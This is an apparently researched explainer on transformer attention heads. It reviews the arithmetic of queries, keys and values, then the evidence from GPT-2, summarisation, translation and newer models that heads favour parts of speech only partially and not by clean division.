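# Multi-head attention: why individual heads do not specialise cleanly by part of speech

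## What an attention head computes and what a clean division of labour would require

A transformer is a neural network that builds a representation of each word in a text by combining it with information from other words. It is the standard architecture for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Attention is the operation that carries information from one word to another, and attention heads are the units that perform it, many of them in parallel. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with eight heads in each attention layer. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, has 96 layers of 96 heads each, or 9,216 heads in total (Sanderson and Sun, 2024, *Attention in transformers, step-by-step*).

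Introductory material tends to say that attention heads specialise, with one linking verbs to their subjects and another linking pronouns to the things they refer to. Some accounts also describe a head that attends to a single class of word, such as nouns. How much of this is true depends on what "specialise" means, which is hard to define without some of the arithmetic.

### Tokens and the residual stream

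Before a transformer processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The model then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. At this stage, the vector contains no information about the surrounding text, apart from a signal for the token's position. In Sanderson and Sun's example, the word *mole* starts with the same numbers whatever it means in the sentence.

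Tokens do not always match words. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) note that *Ralph* is one token after a space but splits into *R* and *alph* at the start of a paragraph. Parts of speech apply to words, so anyone who sorts a head's behaviour by part of speech first has to decide how to treat pieces like *alph*.

A transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, which process every token separately. Each layer reads the token's vector, computes something and adds the result to it rather than replacing it. Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic call this running vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all the layers exchange information through it. (Transformers also rescale the vector around each layer, but this does not affect the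 explanation here.) The stream had 512 numbers per token in the 2017 translation model and has 12,288 in GPT-3.

At any depth, the residual stream at a given token is the sum of the starting vector and everything that earlier heads and feed-forward layers have added. By the middle of the model, the vector at a noun may hold a good deal of information about the surrounding words, so a head that reads from the noun's position may be reading about those words rather than the noun.

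### Queries, keys and values

For each token, an attention head decides which tokens to read from and what to copy from them. It does so with three matrices of learned numbers, $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$. Multiplying a token's vector by these matrices yields three shorter vectors. The query represents the token as the one that is collecting information at the moment. The key represents it as a candidate to read from, and the value is the content that passes along if a head does read from it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, set out the calculation for token $i$ in steps:

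$$q_i = x_i W^Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W^K, \qquad v_j = x_j W^V$$

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the residual-stream vector of token $i$, and $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in the 2017 model. The score $s_{ij}$ is large when the query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ point in similar directions. The third line is the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Each share $\alpha_{ij}$ is an attention weight: the part of the head's reading at token $i$ that goes to token $j$. Vaswani and colleagues write the same calculation for all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices:

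$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so vectors with more entries tend to give scores of larger magnitude. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would push the softmax into a region where its gradients, which training uses to adjust the model, almost vanish.

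In a model that reads from left to right, as most chatbots' models do, a head at *chased* in the sentence *The dog chased a ball* can read only from *The*, *dog* and *chased* itself. A mask sets the scores of later words to minus infinity, which gives them zero weight. If the scores are 2 for *dog*, 1 for *chased* and 0 for *The*, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's result at *chased* is 0.67 times the value vector of *dog*, plus 0.24 times that of *chased*, plus 0.09 times that of *The*.

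Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would have given the same weights, since only the differences between scores count. A token's weight therefore depends on the other tokens in the text. If a head scores one noun 1 higher than each of ten other tokens, the noun receives a weight of only 0.21, because the other ten together outweigh it. If the noun scores 5 higher, it receives 0.94. A mild preference for nouns can therefore look strong in a three-word example but nearly disappear in a paragraph.

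A head also cannot ignore every token, because its attention weights must add up to 1. When no token is relevant, the weight in trained models often collects on a token such as the first one or a separator (a marker between stretches of text). This is called null attention. On a map of attention weights, it can look just like strong attention to the first token because it is relevant.

### How the heads add up

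The heads of a layer all start from the same residual stream, each with its own matrices. In the original formulation, the model lays their results end to end and multiplies the long vector by one more learned matrix, the output matrix $W^O$:

$$\text{MultiHead} = \text{Concat}(\text{head}_1, \ldots, \text{head}_h)\,W^O$$

Written like this, the layer appears to blend the heads together in a way that would make it hard to say what any one of them contributed. Elhage and colleagues show that it does not. Cut $W^O$ into $h$ horizontal slices, one per head. In the 2017 model each slice has 64 rows and 512 columns. The first 64 entries of the long vector come from head 1 and only ever meet the first slice, the next 64 come from head 2 and only meet the second, and so on. The product is therefore a plain sum:

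$$\text{MultiHead} = \text{head}_1 W^O_1 + \text{head}_2 W^O_2 + \cdots + \text{head}_h W^O_h$$

Each term is a full-size vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. McCormick (2025) points out that these vectors never appear separately in the running code, because one large multiplication computes and sums them. Researchers can still recover them, and most head-by-head analysis relies on this.

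Because the heads' outputs are summed, each head's contribution is well defined, and one can look for specialisation by asking what a particular head adds and what happens without it. But later layers receive only the total. If two heads each write half of some vector, the stream ends up the same as if one head had written all of it.

Vaswani and colleagues used several heads so that the model could draw on different kinds of information at different positions at once. A single head has only one set of weights per token, which it uses to take an average. In English-to-German translation tests that held the amount of computation constant, one wide head scored 24.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Eight or sixteen narrower heads scored 25.8, and thirty-two very narrow ones scored 25.4. Adding heads helped up to a point, but nothing in the design ties a head to a type of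 word.

Most current large language models use grouped-query attention, as Tan, Chen and colleagues note in *HydraHead* (2026). In this design, which Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues defined in *GQA* (2023), each group of heads shares one set of keys and values. Each head keeps its own queries and its own slice of the output matrix, and the layer's output is still the sum of the heads' outputs, as the equations in *TransMLA* (2025) show.

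### Where a head reads and what it writes

The four matrices of a head do two separate jobs. The query and key matrices fix the attention weights, and so settle where the head reads. The value matrix and the head's slice of the output matrix settle what it writes once it has read. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*, make the split visible by multiplying the matrices together in pairs:

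$$W_{QK} = W^Q (W^K)^\top, \qquad W_{OV} = W^V W^O_h$$

The first product affects only the scores, and the second only the content. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which one runs the model once, recording every attention weight, and then runs it again with those weights frozen. In the second run the query and key matrices have no effect, which isolates the effect of what the heads write.

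The separation also limits what a single head can express. Elhage and colleagues studied small models with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers, and found heads that read from an earlier *keep* and raise the probability of a next word that fits. Such a head may raise the probability of both *keep … in mind* and *keep … at bay*. Where it reads depends on *keep* and the current word (*in* or *at*), while what it writes depends on *keep* and the next word (*mind* or *bay*). Because the head cannot consider all three words jointly, it must also raise the probability of *keep … in bay* and *keep … at mind*.

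A head whose query and key matrices favour nouns might write which noun it found, whether that noun is singular or plural, or something an earlier layer left at that position. In models slightly larger than their main examples, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose the right pronouns and verb forms. Nouns, pronouns and verbs all carry such information, so a part-of-speech label would fit these heads badly.

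Attention weights, which most visualisations show, describe only where a head reads from, not what it writes. Ferrando and colleagues warn that the weights also do not reflect the magnitude of the vectors they multiply. A weight of 0.67 on a token whose value vector is close to zero adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

### Word classes and grammatical relations

A part of speech is the grammatical class of a word. In *The dog chased a ball*, *dog* and *ball* are nouns, *chased* is a verb, and *The* and *a* are determiners. A dependency relation is a labelled link between two words. In the same sentence, *dog* is the subject of *chased*, *ball* is its direct object, and each determiner attaches to its noun.

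People often run the two together when they talk about attention heads, but they make different predictions. *Dog* and *ball* belong to the same class and stand in different relations to the verb. A head that reads from nouns should attend to both of them. A head that links verbs to their subjects should, at *chased*, attend to *dog* and pass over *ball*. (It would have to be in a model that reads in both directions to have the choice, since a left-to-right model has not yet reached *ball*.)

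Word class also depends on context, which a head can use only to the extent that earlier layers have added it to the token vectors. *Walk* is a noun in *a long walk* and a verb in *they walk home*, but its starting vector is the same in both phrases apart from position. A head in the first layer computes its scores from these starting vectors, so it can favour tokens that are usually nouns but cannot distinguish the noun *walk* from the verb.

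### What introductory accounts claim

The idea that heads specialise goes back to the original paper, in which Vaswani and colleagues suggest that attention could have the side benefit of making models easier to interpret. They write that "individual attention heads clearly learn to perform different tasks" and that many appear to behave in ways related to the syntax and meaning of sentences. The evidence is a handful of attention maps in the appendix, all from layer 5 of the six-layer encoder, the half of the translation model that reads the source text. One map shows attention from the verb *making* to the distant words that complete the phrase *making … more difficult*. Another shows heads that seem to link *its* to what it refers to.

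These pictures support the claim that heads in one layer can behave differently, but they contain no counts over many sentences. They also do not suggest one head per job, since many heads follow the link from *making* and two follow the link from *its*. Vaswani and colleagues do not mention a head for nouns or any other part of speech.

Later teaching material varies in how strongly it claims that heads specialise. Jurafsky and Martin write that heads "might be specialized to represent different linguistic relationships", or might look for particular kinds of patterns. The machine-learning writer Raschka is more cautious. He warns in a tutorial that heads have no fixed jobs, that patterns such as syntax may emerge but need not, and that some heads can be partly redundant.

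The interactive tutorial *Multi-Head Attention Dashboard* presents a layer as "8 specialized pattern recognition systems" and labels the first head with subject-verb relationships. In *LLM4N7*, the newsletter author datapecharcha compares the heads to a panel of experts, including a grammarian that looks only at syntax and a "Reference Resolver" whose "only job is to link pronouns to what they refer to". The tutorial states that nobody assigns these roles in advance.

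Sanderson and Sun come closest to describing a division by word class. In their example, a head matches each noun in *A fluffy blue creature roamed the verdant forest* with the adjectives before it, so that the vector for *creature* takes on the meaning of *fluffy* and *blue*. They say that the example is "made up" and that a head's true behaviour is much harder to parse. They also ask what the same query matrix does with words that are not nouns, answer "Who knows", and suggest that it may serve some other purpose there.

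Other clean examples have a similar origin. Purdue University's *Notebook 2* shows two heads with different patterns, one pairing *cat* with *sat* and the other pairing *The* with *down*. Its designers chose four-dimensional embeddings in which the first two dimensions separate one pair and the last two separate the other, and they gave each head one half. This is a good way to show that two heads *can* attend differently, but it isn't evidence of how training divides the work between heads. The notebook says only that in a trained model one head "might" track syntax while another tracks similarity of meaning.

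The introductory claim is that training gives heads different matrices, that these matrices produce different attention patterns, and that some of the patterns match things a linguist would recognise. Most versions of the claim concern relations between words. Most writers who make it don't go as far as claiming a clean division by part of speech, though a reader could easily come away with that idea.

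### Five requirements for a clean division by word class

For that stronger claim to hold, a head would have to be selective, exclusive, sole, necessary and stable. Each condition comes in degrees, and a head can meet one while failing another. The example used here is a hypothetical noun head.

To be selective, the head must read mostly from one class. "Mostly" needs a baseline, because some classes are more common than others. In *The dog chased a ball*, two of the five words are nouns, so a head that spread its reading evenly would put 0.40 of its weight on nouns. A figure of 0.67 would be a real but moderate preference. Researchers have measured preferences for nouns in heads of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The class could also describe either end of the link. In Sanderson and Sun's example, the head reads *at* nouns and *from* adjectives, so it could reasonably be called a noun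 head or an adjective head. Here, a head's class means the class of the words it reads from.

Exclusivity requires that the head do nothing else. The phrase "only job", used by datapecharcha, implies this condition, while Sanderson and Sun's question about other words leaves it open. A head could strongly favour nouns in ordinary prose but do something unrelated in computer code or lists of dates, which would make it polysemantic, meaning that it performs two or more unrelated functions. Null attention should not count as a second job. A head that has nothing to read at some token and puts its weight on a separator with a value vector close to zero is as near to idle as the softmax allows.

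A sole head is the only head that does a particular job. The maps in the 2017 paper give some reason to doubt that heads are sole, since several heads in one layer follow the same grammatical link. Heads can share a job in this way without hindering the layers above, which receive only the sum of the heads' outputs. Showing that a noun head is sole therefore requires checking every other head, in every layer, and finding that none of them does the same thing.

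A head is necessary if removing it impairs its particular function but leaves the model's other abilities more or less intact. A head whose removal damages everything is important but not specialised. Testing this requires an intervention, and Tan and colleagues describe a common one called activation patching, which uses two inputs that differ by a minimal edit. For example, a model should continue *The keys to the cabinet* with *are* and *The key to the cabinet* with *is*. The researcher runs the model on the first input but replaces only one head's output with that head's output on the second, then measures the gap between the model's scores for *are* and *is*. If the gap shrinks a great deal, the head was necessary for number agreement, and if it barely changes, the model could do without that head. A noun head would have to show a large effect on tasks that depend on finding nouns and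 a small effect on other tasks.

Whether a head is the only one doing a job and whether the model needs that head are separate questions. If two heads do the same job, removing either may have little effect, even though the model needs at least one of them. Elhage and colleagues describe an extreme form of this, in which a head may give no weight to a token because another head already attends to it and does what the first would have done. Conversely, a head may be the only one with a certain role and still be dispensable, because a feed-forward layer or the token's own starting vector supplies the same information.

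Finally, the role must be stable across texts and across training runs that use the same design and data but start from different random seeds. If a head attends to nouns in newspaper sentences but not in dialogue, "noun head" describes only its behaviour on newspapers. Across seeds, some head at roughly the same depth should take up the same role each time, but it need not have the same number. A layer adds up its heads' outputs, so swapping head 1 with head 5, together with their matrices and output slices, does not change what the model computes. A label like "Head 1: Subject-Verb Relationships" can therefore hold for one trained model at most.

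## How strongly individual heads favour particular parts of speech

Selectivity is the easiest of the five requirements to test. It takes a text in which every word is labelled with its part of speech, and a record of each head's attention weights, which are then added up for each part of speech. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, did this for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Many heads favoured a part of speech, but even the head they give as their example for nouns directed more than half of its attention to other parts of speech.

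### Counting attention by word class

The text consisted of 10,000 sentences from English Wikipedia, which OpenAI had left out of GPT-2's training data. A program called spaCy tagged the words. Where GPT-2's tokeniser had split a word, every piece got the tag of the whole word. For each head, Vig and Belinkov then computed the share of attention that goes to a given tag:

$$\text{share}(c) = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\,:\,t_j = c} \alpha_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j)} \alpha_{ij}}$$

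Here $c$ is the tag in question, $t_j$ is the tag of token $j$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, as before. The sums run over all sentences and, within each, over every pair in which token $i$ can attend to token $j$. For nouns, the formula divides the total weight on nouns by the total weight on all tokens.

Before totalling the attention to each part of speech, they excluded attention to the first token of each sentence. This null attention made up 57% of the total on average, and more than 97% in some heads. Including it could change which part of speech a head appears to favour. Suppose that a head at *ball* in *The dog chased a ball* gives a weight of 0.60 to *The*, 0.20 to *dog*, 0.05 each to *chased* and *a*, and 0.10 to *ball* itself. With the first token included, determiners receive 65% of the attention, and the head appears to favour them. If the 0.60 is excluded as null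 attention, nouns receive 0.30 of the remaining 0.40, or 75%.

Later evidence supports the decision to drop it. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, a 2023 language model, on passages from four novels. About 60% of the attention went to tokens that heads use to hold spare attention, such as the first token and line breaks. In two layers, Oskin tried spreading a head's spare attention evenly over the last 64 tokens, which harmed the model more than switching the head off. The spare attention evidently had little effect where it was, but added noise when moved to ordinary words.

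Because of the exclusion, the first word of a sentence never counts, even if a head makes real use of it. For a head that puts 97% of its attention on excluded tokens, the tag shares describe only the remaining 3%. The formula also doesn't rescale the remaining weights at each token to sum to 1, so a token where the head puts 95% of its weight on excluded tokens adds 0.05 to the totals, while one where it puts 10% there adds 0.90. The shares therefore mostly describe what a head attends to at the tokens where it is active, which is probably more useful to know but is not an average over all the words in the text.

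### The size of the preferences in GPT-2

Head 0 in layer 9 (both numbered from 0) gives 43% of its counted attention to nouns, about twice the mean of 21% across all heads.

The other 57% of its counted attention goes to verbs, determiners, punctuation and everything else. Null attention also happens to average 57%, but that is a share of all attention, while the percentages for this head exclude null attention. If this head had an average amount of null attention, nouns would receive only about 18% of its full attention (43% of the remaining 43%).

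The label "noun head" therefore describes a preference rather than an exclusive role, since more than half of this head's attention goes to words that are not tagged as nouns. The 43% covers only common nouns, because spaCy tags proper nouns such as *Florence* separately. Some of the remaining attention may well go to words that most people would also call nouns.

Vig and Belinkov found that for 13 of the 16 tags, at least one head gives the tag more than double its mean share of attention. Doubling the mean is a fairly lenient test, particularly for rare tags. If a tag received 1% of attention on average, a head that gave it 2.1% would pass even though almost all of its attention went to other tags. And among 144 heads, the most extreme one for any tag will be noticeably above the mean even if most heads are much alike.

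They also measured the share of attention that comes *from* each part of speech. Here the preferences were weaker, with at least one head exceeding twice the mean for only 7 of the 16 tags, compared with 13 for attention *to* each part of speech. The "from" shares reflect the words at which a head is active, rather than the words it attends to. Each token's attention weights add up to 1, so if null attention counted, the share coming from nouns would be the percentage of tokens that are nouns, and it would be the same for every head. Differences can arise only because heads have more null attention at some tokens than at others. In the first layers of GPT-2, where heads have very little null attention, the "from" shares stay close to the frequencies of the tags. Deeper in the model, a head's attention might be mostly null at most words but active at commas, which would give punctuation a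 high share.

A head's preference for a tag can also be a by-product of a narrower pattern. Vig and Belinkov searched 100,000 sentences for those that produced each head's largest single attention weights. In layer 11, head 2, the top sentences all have a comma after a place name, as in *Marietta, Georgia*, and the head attends from the comma to the city. This probably helps the model to predict the state or country that comes next. A count by tag would record this as a preference for proper nouns, which is much less specific than the head's actual pattern. Layer 10, head 10 links acronyms to the phrases they stand for, which would raise its share of attention to the word classes in those phrases. Even a head that attends to the previous token whatever it is, as layer 4, head 11 mostly does, ends up with a profile of word classes, because English puts some classes before others. These descriptions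 are also partial, since Vig and Belinkov found that "most heads captured multiple types of patterns".

### A comparison with the text itself

Besides comparing a head with the mean over heads, one can check whether it attends to nouns more than their frequency in the text would predict. Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?*, using transformers they had trained to summarise news articles. Each model has an encoder, which reads the article, and a decoder, which writes the summary. Both have four layers of eight heads. The decoder heads in the study attend to the encoder's vectors for the words of the article.

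For each article, Baan and colleagues counted how often each of 12 word classes occurs. They then repeated the count for each head, this time weighting every word by the total attention it received while the model wrote the summary. If a head pays no regard to word class, the two distributions should be roughly the same. The difference between them is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure whose usual form is:

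$$D = \sum_{c} P(c)\,\ln\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

Here $P(c)$ is the share of the head's attention that goes to class $c$, and $Q(c)$ is that class's share of the words. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions match. For example, if nouns make up 30% of an article but receive 56% of a head's attention, and the shares of all the other classes shrink in proportion, the divergence is about 0.15.

Averaged over 1,000 articles, the divergences of the 32 decoder heads ranged from 0.03 to 0.42 in the first model and from 0.04 to 0.24 in the second. The three most selective heads in each were these:

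| Model | Decoder head | Divergence | Class with the largest share | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layer 1, head 4 | 0.42 | Punctuation | 43% |
| 1 | Layer 2, head 2 | 0.25 | Nouns | 56% |
| 1 | Layer 3, head 3 | 0.19 | Nouns | 35% |
| 2 | Layer 2, head 6 | 0.24 | Nouns | 43% |
| 2 | Layer 1, head 7 | 0.22 | Verbs | 32% |
| 2 | Layer 1, head 6 | 0.19 | Verbs | 34% |

Some heads do favour nouns, verbs or punctuation, but the two that favour verbs still give about two thirds of their attention to other classes. Only one of the 64 decoder heads in the two models gives more than half of its attention to a single class.

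Nouns are the largest class for 29 of the 32 decoder heads in each model, but this is weak evidence that the heads prefer nouns, because the set of 12 classes counts names as nouns and news articles contain many of both. The two heads in model 1 with the smallest divergence give nouns 33% and 34% of their attention, which is probably close to the share of nouns in the articles. By that standard, the 35% in layer 3, head 3 shows no preference for nouns, and the head's divergence must come mostly from other classes. That divergence also varies widely between articles, with a mean of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.18.

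Baan and colleagues conclude that some heads specialise, but only to some extent, and that these heads can also attend to a considerable number of unrelated words. They also question a more basic assumption, since nobody has shown that the encoder's vector at a given position still represents the word at that position.

### Where in the model the preferences appear

Heads with the same preference tend to be at similar depths. In GPT-2, the five heads that give the largest shares of their attention to determiners are all in the first four layers, and the five that give the largest shares to proper nouns are all in the last three. The ten heads with the largest shares of attention coming from punctuation are all in the last six layers.

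Vig and Belinkov suggest that this depends on how much context each class requires. There are few determiners, and words like *the* are easy to recognise from the starting vector alone. Recognising a name, especially one the tokeniser has split, may require information from the surrounding words, which is available only in later layers.

In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) report results that fit the first half of this explanation. They studied token vectors in BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. For each token in each layer, they tested whether vectors pointing in a similar direction tend to be shorter or longer than the rest. In early layers, the tokens surrounded by shorter vectors were overwhelmingly function words, such as determiners and conjunctions. This measure's correlation with the split between function words and content words (nouns,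 verbs and the like) reached 0.8 in places, then weakened in deeper layers. The vectors that early heads read from therefore clearly contain something close to word class. The study did not measure attention heads, so it cannot show that any head uses this information.

In the headline of the poster for their paper, Vig and Belinkov state that attention heads "specialize in different parts of speech at different layer depths". The claim about layer depth is well supported, and the maps beneath the headline show the two tags that divide most neatly between early and late layers, determiners and proper nouns. The word "specialize" is harder to defend in the sense most readers would take it. In the data, heads attend somewhat more to one class than their neighbours do, but a reader who saw only the poster could easily imagine a noun head, a verb head and so on, each attending only to its own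 class.

In the summarisation models, Baan and colleagues found the peaks for nouns, verbs and punctuation only in the decoder heads used to select words for the summary. They found no preference for any part of speech in the encoder's heads, which link one part of the article to another. Most of the encoder's heads attended to neighbouring words.

### Preferences that vary with the training run and the task

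The two summarisation models have the same design and training data and differ only in their seed. They perform about equally well, scoring 38.76 and 38.81 on ROUGE-1, a measure of overlap with summaries written by people, but their heads developed different preferences. Verbs are the largest class for two heads in model 2 but for none of the 32 decoder heads in model 1, so the models do not simply have the same heads in a different order. Model 1's strongest preference is the 43% for punctuation, whereas the highest share among model 2's heads with punctuation as their top class is 29%.

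Baan and colleagues point out that the models may be good at different articles. Model 2 might do better where verbs matter to the summary, and this would not be visible in the models' overall scores. Two models are also a very small sample. Still, the comparison shows that this task, design and dataset do not always produce a verb-leaning head.

The training text also affects how heads specialise. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) trained GPT-2 small from scratch on altered versions of Wikipedia, deleting the function words in some versions and shuffling them or moving them away from the edges of phrases in others. In ordinary English, function words are frequent, tied to particular structures and usually found at the edge of a phrase. Yang and colleagues report that models trained on text with all three properties developed heads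 specialised for function words and relied on those words more. Function words are a broader category than a part of speech, since they include determiners, prepositions, auxiliaries and two kinds of conjunction.

In translation models, the parts of speech that heads attend to can depend on the problem at hand. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, studied four translation systems from 2020 to 2022 (OPUS-MT, M2M100, mBART and NLLB). They put a wrong article, a wrong preposition or a noun with the wrong number into English and French sentences. Then they switched off one encoder head at a time and measured the distance between the vectors of the wrong words and those of the correct words. If the distance was especially large without a certain head, that head had been moving the wrong word's vector towards the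 correct one's. They called these heads Robustness Heads and recorded which parts of speech the heads attended to from the position of the error.

The parts of speech that the heads read from depended on the type of error. For wrong prepositions, they read mainly from verbs, nouns and determiners. For nouns with the wrong number, they read mainly from adjectives and determiners. French determiners received notably more attention than English ones, which makes sense because French articles show whether a noun is singular or plural, while English *the* does not. For wrong articles, the heads read from adjectives, nouns and proper nouns in English but mostly from nouns in French. English adjectives usually come between the article and the noun, where they can determine whether the article should be *a* or *an*.

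Further training on sentences with errors made the models more robust but hardly changed these patterns. In OPUS-MT, for example, the average attention to verbs after a wrong English preposition rose from 0.062 to 0.069. In M2M100, attention to adjectives after a French number error rose from 0.030 to 0.035.

These figures are average scores for attention from a single wrong word, in heads selected for their effect on that word. They are not measured relative to how common each class is, so they cannot be compared with the 43% in GPT-2. The selected heads may also differ from one error to the next, so the study does not show one head changing its preference. It does show that heads can attend to a part of speech because it carries particular information they use, such as whether a noun is plural, and that the class carrying this information can vary by language.

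Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, come closer to testing the same heads on different classes. They studied how two models from the 2023 Pythia family tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words. The word that settles the meaning can be a verb, like *swung* in *He swung the bat*, or a noun, like *promise* in *The promise was broken*. Their result for Pythia-14M, which has 24 heads, is about as close to a division by word class as any of these studies gets. One set of heads attended to the helpful verbs, and an almost entirely different set attended to the helpful nouns.

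The split in the small model did not carry over to the larger Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads. Several heads there read from the helpful word whether it was a noun or a verb, though with some preference for one or the other. A few strongly favoured nouns (such as layer 6, head 5) or verbs (such as layer 4, head 4). There is also some doubt about what the split in the small model means, because the ambiguous word in the sentences is a noun when the helpful word is a verb, and vice versa. A head could be responding to either word, or to the sentence pattern as a whole.

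### Measurements on newer models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated Vig and Belinkov's count for each tag and head on a model released in 2025 or 2026, though more limited work exists.

The closest evidence is a short list in *Prometheus Mind* (2026), a paper about adding memory to an existing language model. It names five heads in layers 4 to 6 of Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model, that on average attend more to verbs than to other words. The list doesn't include the share of attention each head gives to verbs, and a head could qualify with a very slight preference. It therefore shows that verb-leaning heads still exist in a recent model, but not how selective they are.

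Oskin's census of Mistral-7B covers every head and leaves out null attention, but it sorts attention mainly by where the words are and what the head does with them. The largest category took only 23% of the counted attention in the median head. The census distinguishes word types only among words at least 65 tokens back, where content words received 18.4% of the counted attention over all heads and function words received 17.3%. These figures don't measure attention to nouns or verbs separately, but they suggest that the mixed profiles of GPT-2's heads are not peculiar to small, old models.

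Grammar does help predict attention when it is pooled across a model's heads. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, measured how much attention each word of a text receives from all of a model's heads together. Across 67 models, some from 2025, they found that largely the same words received the most attention. They then tried to predict this shared pattern from properties of the words. The best single predictor was grammatical role, here a group of properties that includes part of speech, dependency relation, depth in the sentence's structure and number of dependents. It did better than word frequency, spelling and punctuation, or how predictable the word was.

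Even the prediction from all the properties combined had a correlation of only 0.52 with the shared pattern, compared with 0.88 for a typical model's own attention. Because the properties were combined, we also can't tell how much part of speech contributes by itself. And because Maiorca and colleagues add up the heads before comparing them with the prediction, either a few strongly selective heads or hundreds of mildly selective ones could produce the same result.

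## Telling word class apart from grammatical relation and position

A head can give most of its attention to nouns for reasons that have little to do with their word class. It may follow a grammatical relation that usually ends at a noun, or attend to a fixed position where English tends to put one. Tag counts cannot distinguish these cases, and this includes the count showing that GPT-2's leading noun head gives 43% of its attention to nouns.

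### Three explanations for one pattern

In the sentence *The old dog chased a cat*, a positional head that always attends to the previous token links *chased* to *dog*, as a head linking verbs to their subjects would. It also links *dog* to *old* and *cat* to *a*, so it seems to link nouns to their modifiers. These links match three of the sentence's five dependency relations. Only the links from *old* to *The* and from *a* to *chased* show that the head is positional.

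A noun head would read *dog* at *chased* as well, since a left-to-right model has seen no other noun by then. Small changes to the sentence pull the explanations apart. At *chased*, the three kinds of head would read the following words:

| Sentence | Previous-token head | Noun head | Subject head |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The old dog chased a cat* | *dog* | *dog* | *dog* |
| *The old dog slowly chased a cat* | *slowly* | *dog* | *dog* |
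| *The old dog by the gate chased a cat* | *gate* | *dog* and *gate* | *dog* |

A demonstration that uses only the first sentence supports all three labels equally well.

### The GPT-2 head that matches grammar best

The same confusion turns up in real data. Vig and Belinkov measured how much of each GPT-2 head's attention connects words that stand in a dependency relation. They called this dependency alignment:

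$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)} \alpha_{ij}\, d_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j)} \alpha_{ij}}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is 1 if tokens $i$ and $j$ are in a dependency relation, in either direction, and 0 otherwise. The sums leave out attention to the first token, as the tag counts do.

A second measure, variability, captures how much a head's pattern changes from one sentence to another:

$$\text{variability} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)} |\alpha_{ij} - \bar{\alpha}_{ij}|}{2\sum_{(i,j)} \alpha_{ij}}$$

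The term $\bar{\alpha}_{ij}$ is the average weight between positions $i$ and $j$ over all sentences. A head scores 0 if its weights between positions are the same in every sentence. It scores 0.5 if it attends only to the previous token in half of the sentences and only to the token before that in the other half. Vig and Belinkov used only the first ten tokens of each sentence for this measure, to have enough data at each position.

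Layer 4, head 11 has the highest alignment with dependency relations of all 144 heads, at 0.42, and its attention is also the most tied to position, with a variability of 0.004. It mostly attends to the previous token. In the Wikipedia sentences, two adjacent tokens have a 42% chance of being in a dependency relation, so a head that always attended to the previous token would score 0.42 without using any grammatical information.

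More generally, heads that attend to nearby words tend to have higher alignment, because the chance that two tokens are grammatically related falls with distance, to 7% at five tokens apart and 2% at ten. Across GPT-2's heads, alignment and average attention distance correlate at −0.73. Vig and Belinkov found the highest alignment in the layers where attention spans the shortest distances, so distance partly explains the finding that GPT-2's middle layers follow grammar most closely.

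Alignment can also miss a grammatical pattern. Layer 11, head 10 attends from the end of a long noun phrase back to its main noun. In a phrase about the *prospects* of assistance in a war with *Germany*, it attends from *Germany* to *prospects*, which probably helps the model predict the verb that follows. The two words have no direct dependency relation, so this link adds nothing to the head's alignment.

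### Moving the words around

Variability separates positional heads from the rest by averaging over many sentences. A more direct test is to rearrange the words of one text and see whether the attention moves with them. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) formalise this test in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*. They define a head as behaving positionally on a text if each earlier position keeps its score when the tokens there change places, and symbolically if the scores move with the tokens.

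Urrutia and colleagues prove that a head can behave both positionally and symbolically on the same text only if it gives all the earlier tokens equal scores. Suppose token A scores 3 in position 1, token B scores 1 in position 2, and they swap places. Position 1 must still score 3 if the head is positional, but it now holds B, which must still score 1 if the head is symbolic. Both conditions can hold only if the two original scores were equal. They also prove an approximate version, in which a head that comes close to both behaviours must have nearly uniform scores.

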